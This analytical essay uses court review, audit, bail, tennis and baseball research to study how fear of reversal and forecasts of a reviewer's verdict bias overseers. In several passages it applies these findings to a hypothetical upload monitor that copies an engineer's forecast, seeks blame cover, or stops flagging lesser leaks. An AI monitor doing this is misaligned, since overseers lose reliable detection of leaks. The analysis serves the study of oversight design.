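The Supreme People's Court also launched an internal website in July 2023 where judges can put legal questions to the next court up. *Supreme People's Court's New Court Answers Platform* (Finder and Zeng, 2024) explains that a judge or judge's assistant fills in a form, which has an optional space for the judge's own view, and gets approval from their court's leaders. The higher court assigns a judge to answer, and more senior judges may check the draft. Courts have quotas of questions to answer.

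In 2024 the court's president reported that judges had submitted 280,000 questions. By late August of that year, they had submitted over 650,000 and received more than 550,000 answers. Finder and Zeng suggest that the growth may reflect judges' anxiety about accountability, since an authoritative answer makes mistakes and reversals less likely.

A senior Beijing judge compared the platform to qingshi but considered it quicker. The higher court's answers aren't binding, and the questions are supposed to be abstract, though users report that many closely follow the facts of a particular case. When they do, the higher court answers without hearing from either side's lawyers, who might have raised points that the judges missed. The judge who asked is free to rule differently, but she has a good idea of what will happen on appeal. This makes the platform closer to a pure verdict forecast than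 qingshi is, because a qingshi reply is an order.

Court leaders have encouraged this use. China Daily's *SPC president urges full utilization of legal QA platform* (2024) reports that the president of the Supreme People's Court wanted higher courts to use the platform to guide lower ones. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*, the court intends to combine the platform with a database of more than 5,000 edited cases, and on 30 December 2025 issued a judicial interpretation that drew on judges' questions. Answering common questions with published rules seems clearly better than answering them privately, because litigants can see the rules before they argue their case.

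The higher court can also try the case itself. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (2026) published four examples and reminded lower courts to send up cases they shouldn't hear themselves, including those where courts seriously disagree about the law. In one example, an intermediate court in Shenzhen faced the restructuring of a listed lighting company with more than 100 lawsuits and enforcement cases against it. The court asked the Guangdong high court to take over, and the high court's president led the panel.

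When a higher court takes over a case, it hears the parties before committing to an answer, which removes one of the main objections to qingshi. Any appeal also goes to a court above it that hasn't already given an answer. But taking over a case takes much more of the higher court's time than replying to a question, so it could replace only a small share of the requests.

### Grading judges at Court T

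Much of the evidence on the penalties comes from "Court T", a pseudonym for a basic court in the suburbs of a large city. Two researchers read its 169 internal review reports from 2020 to 2022 and interviewed a vice-president, a division head and three frontline judges. They also contacted judges at 15 other courts and found that such reviews had become routine.

Most of the reports concern judgments that the appeal court had changed, reversed or sent back for retrial. The intermediate court, "Court G", first gives an opinion on whether the trial judge made a mistake. Three or four judges at Court T then look at the file, a review committee considers their report, and the court's adjudication committee makes the final finding. The judge can lose points that affect her bonus and chances of promotion. In many city courts, a judge earns one point for closing 100 cases without a reversal or retrial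 order, so the deductions look like this:

| Finding | Points lost | Clean cases needed to earn them back |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | 0.1 | 10 |
| Major flaw | 0.5–1 | 50–100 |
| Minor error | 2 | 200 |
| Major error | More than 2 | More than 200 |

In 2022 Court T found fault with the judge in 46 of the 95 judgments it reviewed, and it classed 13 of those faults as errors. Even if the other 33 were all ordinary flaws, *R* was large, because judges lost an average of about 0.3 points per reviewed judgment, roughly what they earn for 30 clean cases.

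These penalties don't closely match how badly a judge got the law wrong. One judge received a "major flaw" for confusing two similar characters in a party's name. Minzner had doubted that courts could ever sort the many kinds of judicial mistake into clear grades, and Court T's judges similarly complained that it was hard to predict what would count as a mistake and what as a difference of opinion.

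Court G found a mistake in more than 60% of the 169 judgments. The reviews concentrated on cases that had gone badly on appeal, so this isn't Court T's overall error rate. But it does mean the appeal court often changed a judgment without blaming the judge.

Court T also rejected many of the appeal court's findings. It agreed with 10 of the 11 findings of fault in 2020 but only about 60% of the 29 in 2021. Over the three years, Court G blamed the judge in at least 102 cases, while Court T ultimately did so in 74. Court T never found fault with a judge whom Court G had cleared.

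In one case, a trial judge ordered a couple to pay a builder about one million yuan. The appeal court deducted around half for repairs, although the couple had no invoices for them and the appeal judge didn't explain the figure. The trial judge recalled the appeal judge telling him that the couple had objected strongly to his ruling. Court T decided that the trial judge had applied the law correctly and took no points away. Even if he had predicted the appeal result perfectly, he would have learned very little about what the couple owed.

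The power to clear a judge also gives her own court's leaders more influence over her. She has to consider how they will view a reversal, as well as whether one will happen. Frontline judges believed that cooperative colleagues were treated more leniently than those who seemed unmotivated, so an ambitious judge has a reason to stay on good terms with her superiors. Most judges under review didn't submit a written defence. Reviewers were often reluctant to cost a colleague a bonus because they knew they might be reviewed next.

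Judges at Court T were still informally asking higher courts for advice. Judge Fu had to decide whether a defendant should reimburse the plaintiff for a 2 million yuan penalty paid to someone else. He consulted the high court twice and an intermediate court once, then ruled for the defendant. The appeal court reversed him anyway and criticized his understanding of the penalty. So even a judge who gets direct advice from higher courts can wrongly predict how an appeal will be decided, particularly if a different judge or court hears it.

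Yet Fu lost no points. He described his consultations in his defence, and the reviewers attributed the reversal to differing interpretations of the law. They might have concluded this anyway, but if the calls helped, asking for instructions both makes a reversal less likely and reduces the judge's penalty if one happens. Asking would then be worthwhile even when the answer is unreliable.

Calling the high court before ruling may also let judges share responsibility for their decisions, as they could before recent reforms. Superiors used to approve judgments before judges issued them, which exposed judges to pressure but spread the blame. By official estimates, judges or panels now sign off on more than 98% of cases without further supervision, and they remain accountable for those decisions for life.

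This evidence shows why a judge would want to know the higher court's view, and that some judges go to considerable trouble to find out. It doesn't show how often they give up their own view as a result. Suppose the judge in the builder's case had thought the builder should get the full million, but had awarded half after asking the appeal court, and the ruling had been upheld. The case would probably never have appeared in Court T's reports, because it would have looked like a success.

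### Following an order and following a forecast

A court may obey a formal reply out of fear, or simply because the rules require it. The judge may also have had no firm view to give up, since people tend to ask when they are unsure. In a politically sensitive case, she may follow the reply because it protects her from local officials, even if she already agreed with it. The Party's guidelines treat outside interference as a continuing problem. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines highlighting independent, impartial judicial work* (2025) reports that they call for strict records of anyone who meddles in a case.

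Comparing courts that ask with courts that don't wouldn't separate these influences. The answers platform allows a better test, because its answers aren't binding and some judges write down their own view before they receive one. A researcher with access could take the cases in which the higher court disagreed with the judge's view and count how often the judge switched. If, among cases of similar difficulty and political sensitivity, judges switched more often when an appeal was likely, that would suggest they feared reversal.

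The sample would leave out judges who preferred not to commit themselves on the form, and those judges may worry most about disagreeing with the appeal court.

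## Experiments on people who know their reviewer's view

Chinese judges choose whether to ask the appeal court about a case, so the judges who ask may differ from those who don't. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign who learns the reviewer's view. But participants usually have little at stake, and the reviewer is often only described to them in writing.

### Answering to a liberal or a conservative

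In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. One group answered anonymously. Everyone else expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some knew nothing about this person's views, while others learned that the person was consistently liberal or conservative.

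Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies, and the rest gave their ratings first. Trained scorers then graded the written thoughts for complexity. Someone who simply called capital punishment barbaric scored 1 out of 7, while someone torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. In this table, a higher opinion score is more liberal:

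| Audience | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, ratings first | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who wrote their thoughts first moved about 0.7 points towards the views of a liberal audience and 0.4 points towards those of a conservative one. When they didn't know the audience's views, they hardly moved, but they thought in more complex ways.

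People who gave their ratings first also knew who their audience was, yet their opinions didn't shift reliably. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had expected conformity to be a quick way to avoid thinking. They concluded that participants had instead tried to see each issue as the other person did, and had adopted some of that view. The written thoughts fit this explanation, because those facing a liberal listed about half as many conservative thoughts as those facing a conservative, even though participants believed the thoughts were confidential. Adjusting for the thoughts reduced the shift in opinions but didn't remove it, so participants had probably changed their minds a little and also slanted their answers a little toward their audience's view.

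Nobody can say which participants were right about capital punishment. The other person had no power to overrule them, so the experiment shows that people conform even when they have no reason to fear reversal. It can't show how much more they would conform if their decisions could be overruled.

In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that people sometimes shift towards an audience's views without being aware of it, and at other times do so deliberately and return to their own views once the audience has gone. He calls the deliberate shifts "elastic-band shifts".

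### When accountability helps

The National Academies, an American scientific body, cites experiments in which having to answer to someone improved people's probability estimates and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. In other experiments, it made people defensive or more easily distracted by irrelevant details.

Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concluded that people think most carefully if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people decide than about what they decide. The timing matters because people who have already taken a position tend to defend it. In a murder-trial experiment that Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes, accountability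 improved how people handled the evidence only if they knew about it before seeing any evidence.

A verdict forecast removes one of these conditions, because the overseer knows the reviewer's view. It may also weaken another, because an overseer that knows which answer will pass review has less reason to attend to how it reached that answer.

### Auditors and their managers

In an audit firm, junior staff gather evidence about a client's accounts and record it in *workpapers*, which managers and partners review. Juniors often learn what their superiors think by working with them. They also have a reason to care, because reviewers rate juniors' performance higher when the workpapers match the reviewer's opinion, according to research cited in *The Effect of Review Mode and Reviewer Preference on Auditors' Performance* (Duh, Lin and Liao, 2016). The paper also describes a 1997 experiment in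 which Tan, Jubb and Houghton told auditors how risky a supervisor thought a client's inventory was. The supervisor's assessment had a significant effect on the auditors' own assessments.

For their own experiment, Duh and colleagues recruited auditors with three to five years' experience at a large firm in Taiwan, and used the answers of 78 of them. The auditors rated, from 1 to 10, how well a client had explained a change in the amount its customers owed, and listed the evidence they had considered. Some learned that their manager trusted the client, some that the manager was sceptical, and some nothing about the manager's attitude. Some also expected the manager to question them in person, and others expected an email. These are the averages for the auditors who knew their manager's attitude:

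| | In person, trusting manager | In person, sceptical manager | Email, trusting manager | Email, sceptical manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the explanation | 6.92 | 5.85 | 6.38 | 5.46 |
| Evidence listed for it | 2.85 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| Evidence listed against it | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The manager's attitude moved the rating by about one point, but it had a much larger effect on the evidence the auditors listed. After reading the same file, the 13 auditors who were going to meet a trusting manager listed one piece of evidence against the client between them, while the 13 who were going to meet a sceptical manager listed 32.

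Auditors who didn't know their manager's attitude gave almost the same ratings as those with a sceptical manager. Turner (2001), in *Accountability Demands and the Auditor's Evidence Search Strategy*, found that auditors who knew nothing about their reviewer also generally searched for evidence as if the reviewer were sceptical. But if the reviewer was worried about wasting time on evidence against the client, auditors examined fewer items, mostly ones suggested by the client's explanation. A forecast that the reviewer will object might therefore change little, because careful auditors already prepare for objections, but a forecast of approval could be much more harmful, since auditors would take it to mean they can stop looking.

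Pressure to please clients may have a similar effect. In an experiment by Hatfield (2000), accountants switched from their first opinion to their supervisor's only when the supervisor's opinion favoured the client.

### A changed verdict and a changed reading

An auditor who lists no evidence against the client may have noticed problems but left them out because the manager will read the list, or may never have taken them seriously. The results from the Taiwanese firm suggest that some auditors tailored their lists to the manager. When auditors expected an email instead of a meeting, the gap in listed evidence shrank a lot, while the gap in ratings barely changed.

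If an overseer changes only its verdict, someone can still find out what it thinks. Suppose the monitor copies a perfect forecast of the engineer's verdict but still recognizes a leak. A third person could ask it privately where it disagreed with the engineer, and check those uploads. But suppose the forecast has persuaded the monitor that the passwords in a file are only test data. Its honest private answer now matches its official one, so the third person has no disagreement to check. Asking the monitor again won't recover the lost information, though someone could give the file to a monitor that hasn't seen the forecast.

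The best evidence that knowing a reviewer's view changes how people interpret information comes from *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review* (Wilks, 2002). Auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. Some learned the reviewing partner's view before they evaluated the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Those who learned it beforehand rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view, and their final judgments agreed with it more.

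Both groups knew the partner's view by the time they made their final judgment, so they had the same reason to please the partner and the same chance to learn from the partner's opinion. Neither explains why the early group agreed more. The late group had already evaluated the evidence when they learned the partner's view, so some of the difference could come from their wanting to stay consistent with what they'd said. That consistency would be useful because it would protect a reading of the evidence they had formed on their own.

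Suppose an auditor starts with even odds that a company will fail, then finds four independent warning signs that each double the odds, raising them to 16 to 1. The partner expects the company to survive, and that opinion is reliable enough to divide the odds by three, which still leaves an 84% chance of failure. If the auditor instead hears the partner first and comes to see all four warning signs as meaningless, only the partner's opinion is left and the chance falls to 25%. She has then counted that opinion five times, once as evidence in its own right and once in dismissing each warning sign.

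People can distort evidence even when they have no boss to please. According to *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, both groups distorted new information to favour the option they already leaned towards. Auditors did this less than salespeople, but making them accountable for their decisions didn't reduce the distortion. An early forecast of the reviewer's judgement may bias an overseer in the same way, by making it favour one option before it has looked at the evidence. If so, removing the penalty for reversal wouldn't fully solve the problem, but delaying the forecast might.

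### Reviewers who expect tailored work

A reviewer who knew that juniors tailor their work could try to correct for it. Wilks ran a second experiment to see whether auditors anticipate the distortion. The auditors expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but didn't expect subordinates who learned the supervisor's view earlier to agree more.

Reviewers also seem to notice tailoring less when it is aimed at them. *A field based analysis of audit workpaper review* studied experienced public-sector auditors, who believed their reviewers cared about very different things. The auditors adjusted both the presentation and the content of their workpapers to suit each reviewer, but were less aware of other people doing this for them.

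Reviewers can discount tailored work when they recognize it. In *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions*, Tan and Yip-Ow (2001) had auditors review a memo about whether a client's major customer would pay its debt. Some memos presented the evidence neutrally, while others emphasized the evidence that supported their conclusion. Reviewers gave less weight to the conclusions of the slanted memos.

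Tan and Trotman (2003), in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, tested how well reviewers found mistakes in the conclusions and documentation. Expecting work tailored to their views sometimes helped reviewers and sometimes hindered them, depending partly on how alert they were to tailoring. A reviewer who expects a slanted conclusion might, for example, check it closely and skim the supporting documents.

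A manager who knows that a junior always writes "the customer will pay" can ignore that conclusion and read the evidence. But if the junior stopped looking once the answer seemed acceptable, the manager would have to redo the search.

### Cover for a bad decision

An overseer may also follow a recommendation so that someone else shares the blame if things go wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied this among Kentucky judges who decided whether defendants had to pay to leave jail before trial. The judges already had a computer-generated prediction of each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how it calculated the risk.

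Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50% compared with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. Part of the rise came about because the new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges were already using the predictions in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she finds that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk line.

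She also looked at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. A judge could hardly have learned anything new about them from a risk label, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright thinks the recommendations made mistakes less damaging for judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. The results are consistent with this explanation, but also with judges respecting the state's opinion about how much risk is acceptable. The study separates the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the risk information better than it separates these two reasons for following the recommendation.

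*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers some support for the idea of cover. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they soon returned to their usual behavior. A judge has more to fear from a mistake at election time. But judges might also detain more people before an election to look tough, whatever the algorithm recommends.

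A verdict forecast could provide cover in the same way, even though it doesn't recommend anything. Suppose an overseer cares only about avoiding blame for mistakes. In the two-outcome model, with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.7, an overseer whose evidence conflicts with a perfect forecast is wrong 37% of the time if it trusts the evidence and 63% of the time if it follows the forecast. It would still get less blame by following the forecast if the excuse "the engineer would have approved it anyway" removes more than about 42% of the blame. This doesn't depend on the review rate, so even an overseer whose decisions nobody reviews might follow the forecast, as long as people eventually discover its mistakes.

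### An 80% chance that the manager agrees

None of these experiments gave overseers an accurate forecast of how their reviewer would rule on the case in front of them. The closest is *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments* (Duh, Chang and Chen, 2007), a study of 136 fairly junior auditors from a large firm in Taiwan. Some read that there was an 80% chance their manager would accept a client's explanation, and others read that there was a 10% chance.

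In one version of the task, the client attributed a sharp rise in its profit margin to better technology and a different mix of products. The auditors rated the chance that this explained the rise before and after reading about the manager. On average, those who read "80%" raised their estimates by 7.5 points, while those who read "10%" lowered theirs by 8.5.

That 16-point gap probably exaggerates the effect. Before they knew anything about the manager, the "80%" group estimated 62.5 on average and the "10%" group 73.1. Estimates that start unusually high or low tend to drift back towards the middle anyway. The final averages were 70.0 and 64.6, a difference that could easily be chance with only 12 and 13 people in the groups. Duh and colleagues did find a significant difference after adjusting for the starting estimates.

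The "80%" group also read that the manager considered the client credible and wanted any extra hours justified, while the "10%" group read that the manager distrusted the client's explanations and checked every detail. An auditor might respond to those wishes and ignore the percentage. The percentage also described what the manager would "generally" do, so it was closer to a leaning than to a forecast for a single case.

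In the other version, the auditors checked a client's controls over purchasing. The prices on two of 32 orders didn't match the invoices, and the client blamed a price rise by the supplier. Here the manager's attitude made almost no difference. The estimates fell by 6.7 points in the "80%" group and 8.7 in the "10%" group. Duh and colleagues had predicted this, because checking controls follows clearer rules and leaves less room to justify a convenient answer.

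The two-outcome model similarly predicts that an overseer confident in its own reading will conform only if it has a stronger fear of reversal. A clear rule such as "no passwords outside the internal network" might therefore protect a monitor's independence better than an instruction to use good judgment, though the evidence is weak because the groups had only 11 to 16 auditors.

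## How review shifts errors and moves decisions out of its reach

When tennis players gained the right to challenge line calls, officials began making more mistakes of one kind and fewer of the other.

The two-outcome model leaves out this response because it treats all reversals alike. It also lets the overseer decide only whether to pass or flag, although a judge can often reach the same result through a finding that a higher court rarely overturns.

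### Criterion and sensitivity

Suppose the monitor gives every upload a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags anything above 50. It flags 80 out of 100 leaks and 20 out of 100 harmless files. If the cut-off were raised to 70, it might flag 60 of the leaks and 8 of the harmless files. It would raise fewer false alarms and miss more leaks, but it could tell leaks from harmless files as well as before.

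Psychologists call the cut-off the *criterion*. *Sensitivity* is how well the scores separate leaks from harmless files. A monitor with better sensitivity might flag 90 leaks and 10 harmless files, so it would make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

The best criterion for an overseer depends on what each mistake costs it. Let *x* be the chance that a tennis ball was out, as far as the official can tell. Calling it out is a mistake with probability 1 − *x*, and calling it in is a mistake with probability *x*. If a mistaken "out" costs the official *C*<sub>out</sub> and a mistaken "in" costs *C*<sub>in</sub>, the official does better to call the ball out when

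*x* > *C*<sub>out</sub>/(*C*<sub>out</sub> + *C*<sub>in</sub>).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the official should call a ball "out" whenever it was more likely out than in. If a mistaken "out" is twice as bad as a mistaken "in", the official should be at least 67% sure the ball was out before calling it.

When the reviewer is always right, the loss from each kind of mistake is *A* + *rR*, where *A* is the value of being right, *r* is the risk of a reversal, and *R* is how much the reversal hurts the overseer. Fear of reversal therefore doesn't move the criterion if both kinds of mistake carry the same risk and both reversals hurt equally. Otherwise it does, even if the overseer has no forecast of the reviewer's judgment.

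### Hawk-Eye and the close calls

Hawk-Eye is a camera system that reconstructs where a tennis ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm. From 2006, players at many professional tournaments could challenge a call, and the Hawk-Eye result shown on the stadium screen was final. They had two or three challenges per set and lost one only when the official was right.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares officials' first calls with and without review in 698 men's matches from 2005 to 2008. The comparison was possible because the cameras were already running at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. Before review, officials wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls on balls up to 20 mm inside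 the line was 4.1 points lower.

The second figure alone could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the criterion moved is that mistakes on one side of the line rose by 14.5 points relative to the other (p = 0.034). When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments they could observe both with and without review, this difference shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

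The likely reason for the shift is that a wrong "out" call is harder to correct than a wrong "in" call. If an official calls a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the point is over and the winner is clear. If the official calls it out and Hawk-Eye shows it was in, the call has already stopped play. The umpire in charge must then award the point or have it replayed, depending on whether the other player could have returned the ball, and players can dispute that decision too.

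Officials who only wanted fewer reversals should have shifted toward calling balls "out". On balls within 100 mm of the line, players got 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls corrected but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. If fear of reversal explains the shift toward "in" calls, a reversed "out" call must hurt an official more than about 1.5 times as much as a reversed "in" call.

But officials may simply have learned from the replays. These are the mistakes per 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of the line:

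| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Mistaken "out" calls | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| All mistaken first calls | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Mistakes left after challenges | 13.9 | 9.0 |

Before review, officials called too many balls out. With review, wrong "out" calls and wrong "in" calls were almost equally common, roughly as one would expect if officials had noticed their bias and fixed it. The shift also built up over months, which fits learning at least as well as it fits a sudden change in incentives.

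Officials' reactions during a match give some support to the idea that they particularly disliked having "out" calls reversed. After a reversal, they moved their next close calls away from the mistake that Hawk-Eye had just exposed. In one version of the analysis, each reversed "out" call moved them 8.9 points further than each reversed "in" call did. This asymmetry is less certain when reversals are compared with challenges that the official won, so the motive remains unclear, although a senior tennis official from the period confirmed that nobody had told umpires to call more balls in.

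With review, officials' overall error rate on calls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. But on the hardest calls, serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, their error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

Whether the new mix of errors is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does to everyone else. If officials had kept making the same first calls, challenges would have removed about 3.7 mistakes per 100 close balls. Because their calls changed, the total fell by about 4.9. But Almog and colleagues calculate that if a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the change in officials' calls would make review worth less than it first appeared. For the upload monitor, letting a leak through could easily be more than four times as bad as a false alarm, so a manager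 who tested a review system on the monitor's old decisions could badly misjudge the system's value.

### Baseball's new strike zone

Baseball offers a larger but less tidy test. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box, and a ball if it missed. In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge these calls. A camera system then determines the final call. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge if it succeeds.

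Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, studied 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to August 2026. They also had records of 8,447 challenges, of which 53.6% succeeded. To separate criterion from sensitivity, they modelled the chance of a strike call near one edge of the zone as

P(strike) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*d* + *α*)/*σ*</sup>),

where *d* is how many inches inside the edge the pitch was. The umpire's own boundary lies *α* inches outside the official edge, and a pitch exactly on that boundary has a 50% chance of a strike call. The other number, *σ*, measures how blurred the boundary is. A pitch that is *σ* inches further in has a 73% chance, so a smaller *σ* means better sensitivity.

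Umpires' boundary had been moving for years, so Lee and colleagues compared 2026 with a projection of the earlier trend. The boundary moved inward, towards the machine's zone, by more than projected, while the blur kept shrinking at about its earlier rate. Review thus coincided with a change in where umpires drew the line, but no extra improvement in how well they saw the ball.

The errors changed accordingly. From 2015 to 2025, umpires called strikes on 42% of the fastballs that missed the zone by three inches or less, but in 2026 that share fell to 25%. For fastballs inside the zone and within three inches of an edge, the share wrongly called balls stayed at 15%. For changeups, which are slower, the inward move led umpires to call more good pitches balls, and that share rose from 13% to 18%.

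These results can't show that the threat of review moved the boundary, because the league introduced a new definition of the strike zone, based on each batter's height, at the same time. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the same zone and adjusted for the official definition, but an umpire who merely learned the new definition would also have moved towards it. Every umpire faced both changes, so there is no comparison group.

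Individual reversals seem to have affected umpires only briefly. After a successful challenge showed that an umpire's zone was too small, the umpire widened it at that edge for the rest of the game. The estimate of the opposite adjustment, after a call showed that the zone was too large, was too uncertain to rely on. Neither adjustment was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, although a small lasting effect could have been missed. The Norwegian judges, by contrast, applied what they learned from a reversal to later defendants. If umpires' reactions fade this quickly, the season-long shift probably came more from knowing the new zone or expecting challenges than from the reversals.

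Before 2026, umpires tended to give batters with several All-Star selections a smaller strike zone, which favoured them. The gap between these batters and others narrowed considerably in 2026, which was one clear benefit of the change.

### Who challenges, and how often

Among calls that were wrong by one to three inches, the batting side challenged 19% to 30% of wrong strikes, and the fielding side challenged 31% to 65% of wrong balls. An umpire who wants to avoid reversals therefore has a reason to lean towards strikes. But the overall boundary moved towards fewer strikes, so matching the machine's zone must have mattered more.

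The pressure can also change during a game, for instance when one team runs out of challenges. Almog and colleagues report that *Avoiding Being Caught*, a 2026 study by Michopoulos and colleagues, shows that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within games. This is better evidence of strategic behaviour than the season-long shift, because the definition of the zone stays the same throughout a game.

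Hübert shows how the same thing could happen in court, even if every judge is unbiased and wants the right outcome. Suppose a tenant sues a large company, and the trial judge thinks each side is equally likely to be right. Whoever loses can work on an appeal and may find proof that the judge made a mistake. The appeal court reverses the ruling if it sees such proof. Otherwise, in the cases that matter here, it lets the ruling stand.

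The loser first decides how hard to work. Let *w* be the chance that the ruling was wrong and *a* the chance that the loser's work would uncover a mistake if there was one. Winning is worth 1, and the work costs ½*ca*², where *c* is lower for a party with more money and better lawyers. The loser gains *aw* − ½*ca*² on average, which is highest when *a* = *w*/*c*. Either party therefore works harder when the ruling looks more doubtful, and the company works harder than the tenant would against an equally doubtful ruling.

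In one of his illustrations, Hübert sets *c* at 1.1 for the stronger party and 2 for the weaker one. For an evenly balanced case, this gives:

| | Judge rules for the company | Judge rules for the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ruling is wrong | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the loser could prove a mistake | 25% | 45% |
| Chance of a reversal | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| Chance that the case ends correctly | 62.5% | 72.7% |

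Because the company is better at finding mistakes, ruling for the tenant makes a correct final outcome and a reversal each about 10 percentage points more likely. If the judge values a correct outcome at *A* and dislikes reversal by *R*, she should rule for the tenant when *A* is larger and for the company when *R* is larger.

So a judge who doesn't much mind reversal leans towards the weaker party and lets the stronger one correct her, while a judge who strongly dislikes reversal leans towards the stronger party to avoid being reversed. This changes her ruling only in close cases. With these costs and *R* at three times *A*, she would have to be at least 54% sure that the tenant was right, instead of 50%, to rule for the tenant.

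In this model, fear of reversal can also help by making the judge work harder to get the case right. A judge who cares more about a correct outcome than about being reversed may work less, since she can count on the loser to find her mistakes. But whatever a judge's attitude to reversal, leaning towards one side lets her work less than an impartial rule would require.

The result assumes that an appeal's success depends on finding a mistake. If appeal judges reversed mainly because they disagreed about the law, the company's extra resources might matter less. Still, the result shows why an unbiased reviewer can produce biased overseers if the parties decide what the reviewer sees.

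The upload monitor may face an even more lopsided version, since its wrong passes may have no losing party to complain. Suppose the engineer is always right and examines half of the wrong flags but none of the wrong passes, and *R* is twice *A*. The monitor loses 2*A* on average for a wrong flag and only *A* for a wrong pass, so it flags a file only when it is more than 67% sure of a leak.

### Reversals that cost the reviewer nothing

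A reviewer who examines the case properly gives a like-minded overseer little to fear. That changes if the reviewer can reverse without looking. In *Reviewing Fast or Slow*, Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni model such "summary" reversals by the US Supreme Court. Their running example is police searches:

1. The lower court sees how intrusive a search was and rules for or against the police.
2. The higher court sees the ruling but not the facts. It is fairly conservative and objects only to very intrusive searches.
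3. It doesn't know whether the lower court shares this view or is more liberal. A ruling against the police therefore looks suspicious.
4. It can pay for a full review, learn the facts and reverse only if the ruling was wrong. Or it can save the effort and either let the ruling stand or reverse it without learning the facts.
5. The lower court dislikes both kinds of reversal equally.

If full review were the only option, a lower court that shared the higher court's view would always rule honestly, because the higher court would agree with it after seeing the facts. A more liberal court would sometimes follow its own view and hope to escape review.

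Summary reversal restrains the liberal court further, since its suspicious rulings are now riskier. But the like-minded court's correct rulings against the police look just as suspicious. Suppose such a ruling has a 10% chance of summary reversal, the court loses 1 if reversed, and it values the right outcome in this case at *g*. Ruling correctly is worth 0.9*g* − 0.1 on average. If the higher court never examines rulings for the police, ruling wrongly for them is worth zero. When *g* is below about 0.11, which happens when the search was only slightly too intrusive, the like-minded court will therefore pander by ruling for the police, even though neither court would want that ruling if both knew the facts.

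Pandering also makes a lower court's rulings against its own leanings less trustworthy. A conservative higher court could normally trust a liberal-leaning lower court that ruled for the police, because that court would do so only when the facts strongly favored them. When some of those rulings are pandering, the higher court has to check them occasionally too.

Having the quick option can help or hurt the higher court overall. In the model, the liberal court's better behaviour outweighs the like-minded court's pandering, so the lower courts' rulings improve on average. But those rulings also reveal more about the facts, so a full review adds less. The higher court gains from the quick option when full review takes a lot of resources. It can lose when full review takes few resources, its own views are moderate and the other possible lower court is very liberal.

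The higher court has trouble avoiding this loss by using summary reversal less, because it decides whether to reverse after the lower court has ruled. A lower court that has just ruled against the police hasn't pandered in that case, so restraint seems pointless by then. Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni suggest that a rule or norm against quick reversals could help the higher court by committing it to restraint in advance.

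Harsher penalties for reversal are a less reliable remedy. They make the liberal court more obedient, which reduces the need for summary reversals, but they also make the like-minded court fear those reversals more. In one of the model's examples, pandering first rises and then falls as the penalty grows.

An engineer who dismisses flags without opening the files creates the same problem. Even if the monitor and the engineer both aim to stop leaks, a monitor that tries to avoid having its flags dismissed will stop flagging the less serious leaks.

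### Findings of fact as a refuge

A judge can sometimes keep the result she wants and avoid close review by basing it on different grounds. American federal sentencing gave judges an unusually clear choice of grounds. Under guidelines introduced in 1987, a judge used the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record to look up a range of prison terms in a table with 258 boxes.

The judge could then change the sentence with an *adjustment* based on a fact about the crime. For example, the seriousness score dropped by two levels for a "minor" participant and four for a "minimal" one, with no sharp line between them. Each level moved the ends of the sentencing range by 10% to 15%. Appeal courts overturned such findings only for clear error.

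A *departure* was a sentence outside the range. To depart, the judge had to conclude that the case had features the guidelines didn't adequately account for. That conclusion was partly a question of law, and appeal courts examined it much more closely.

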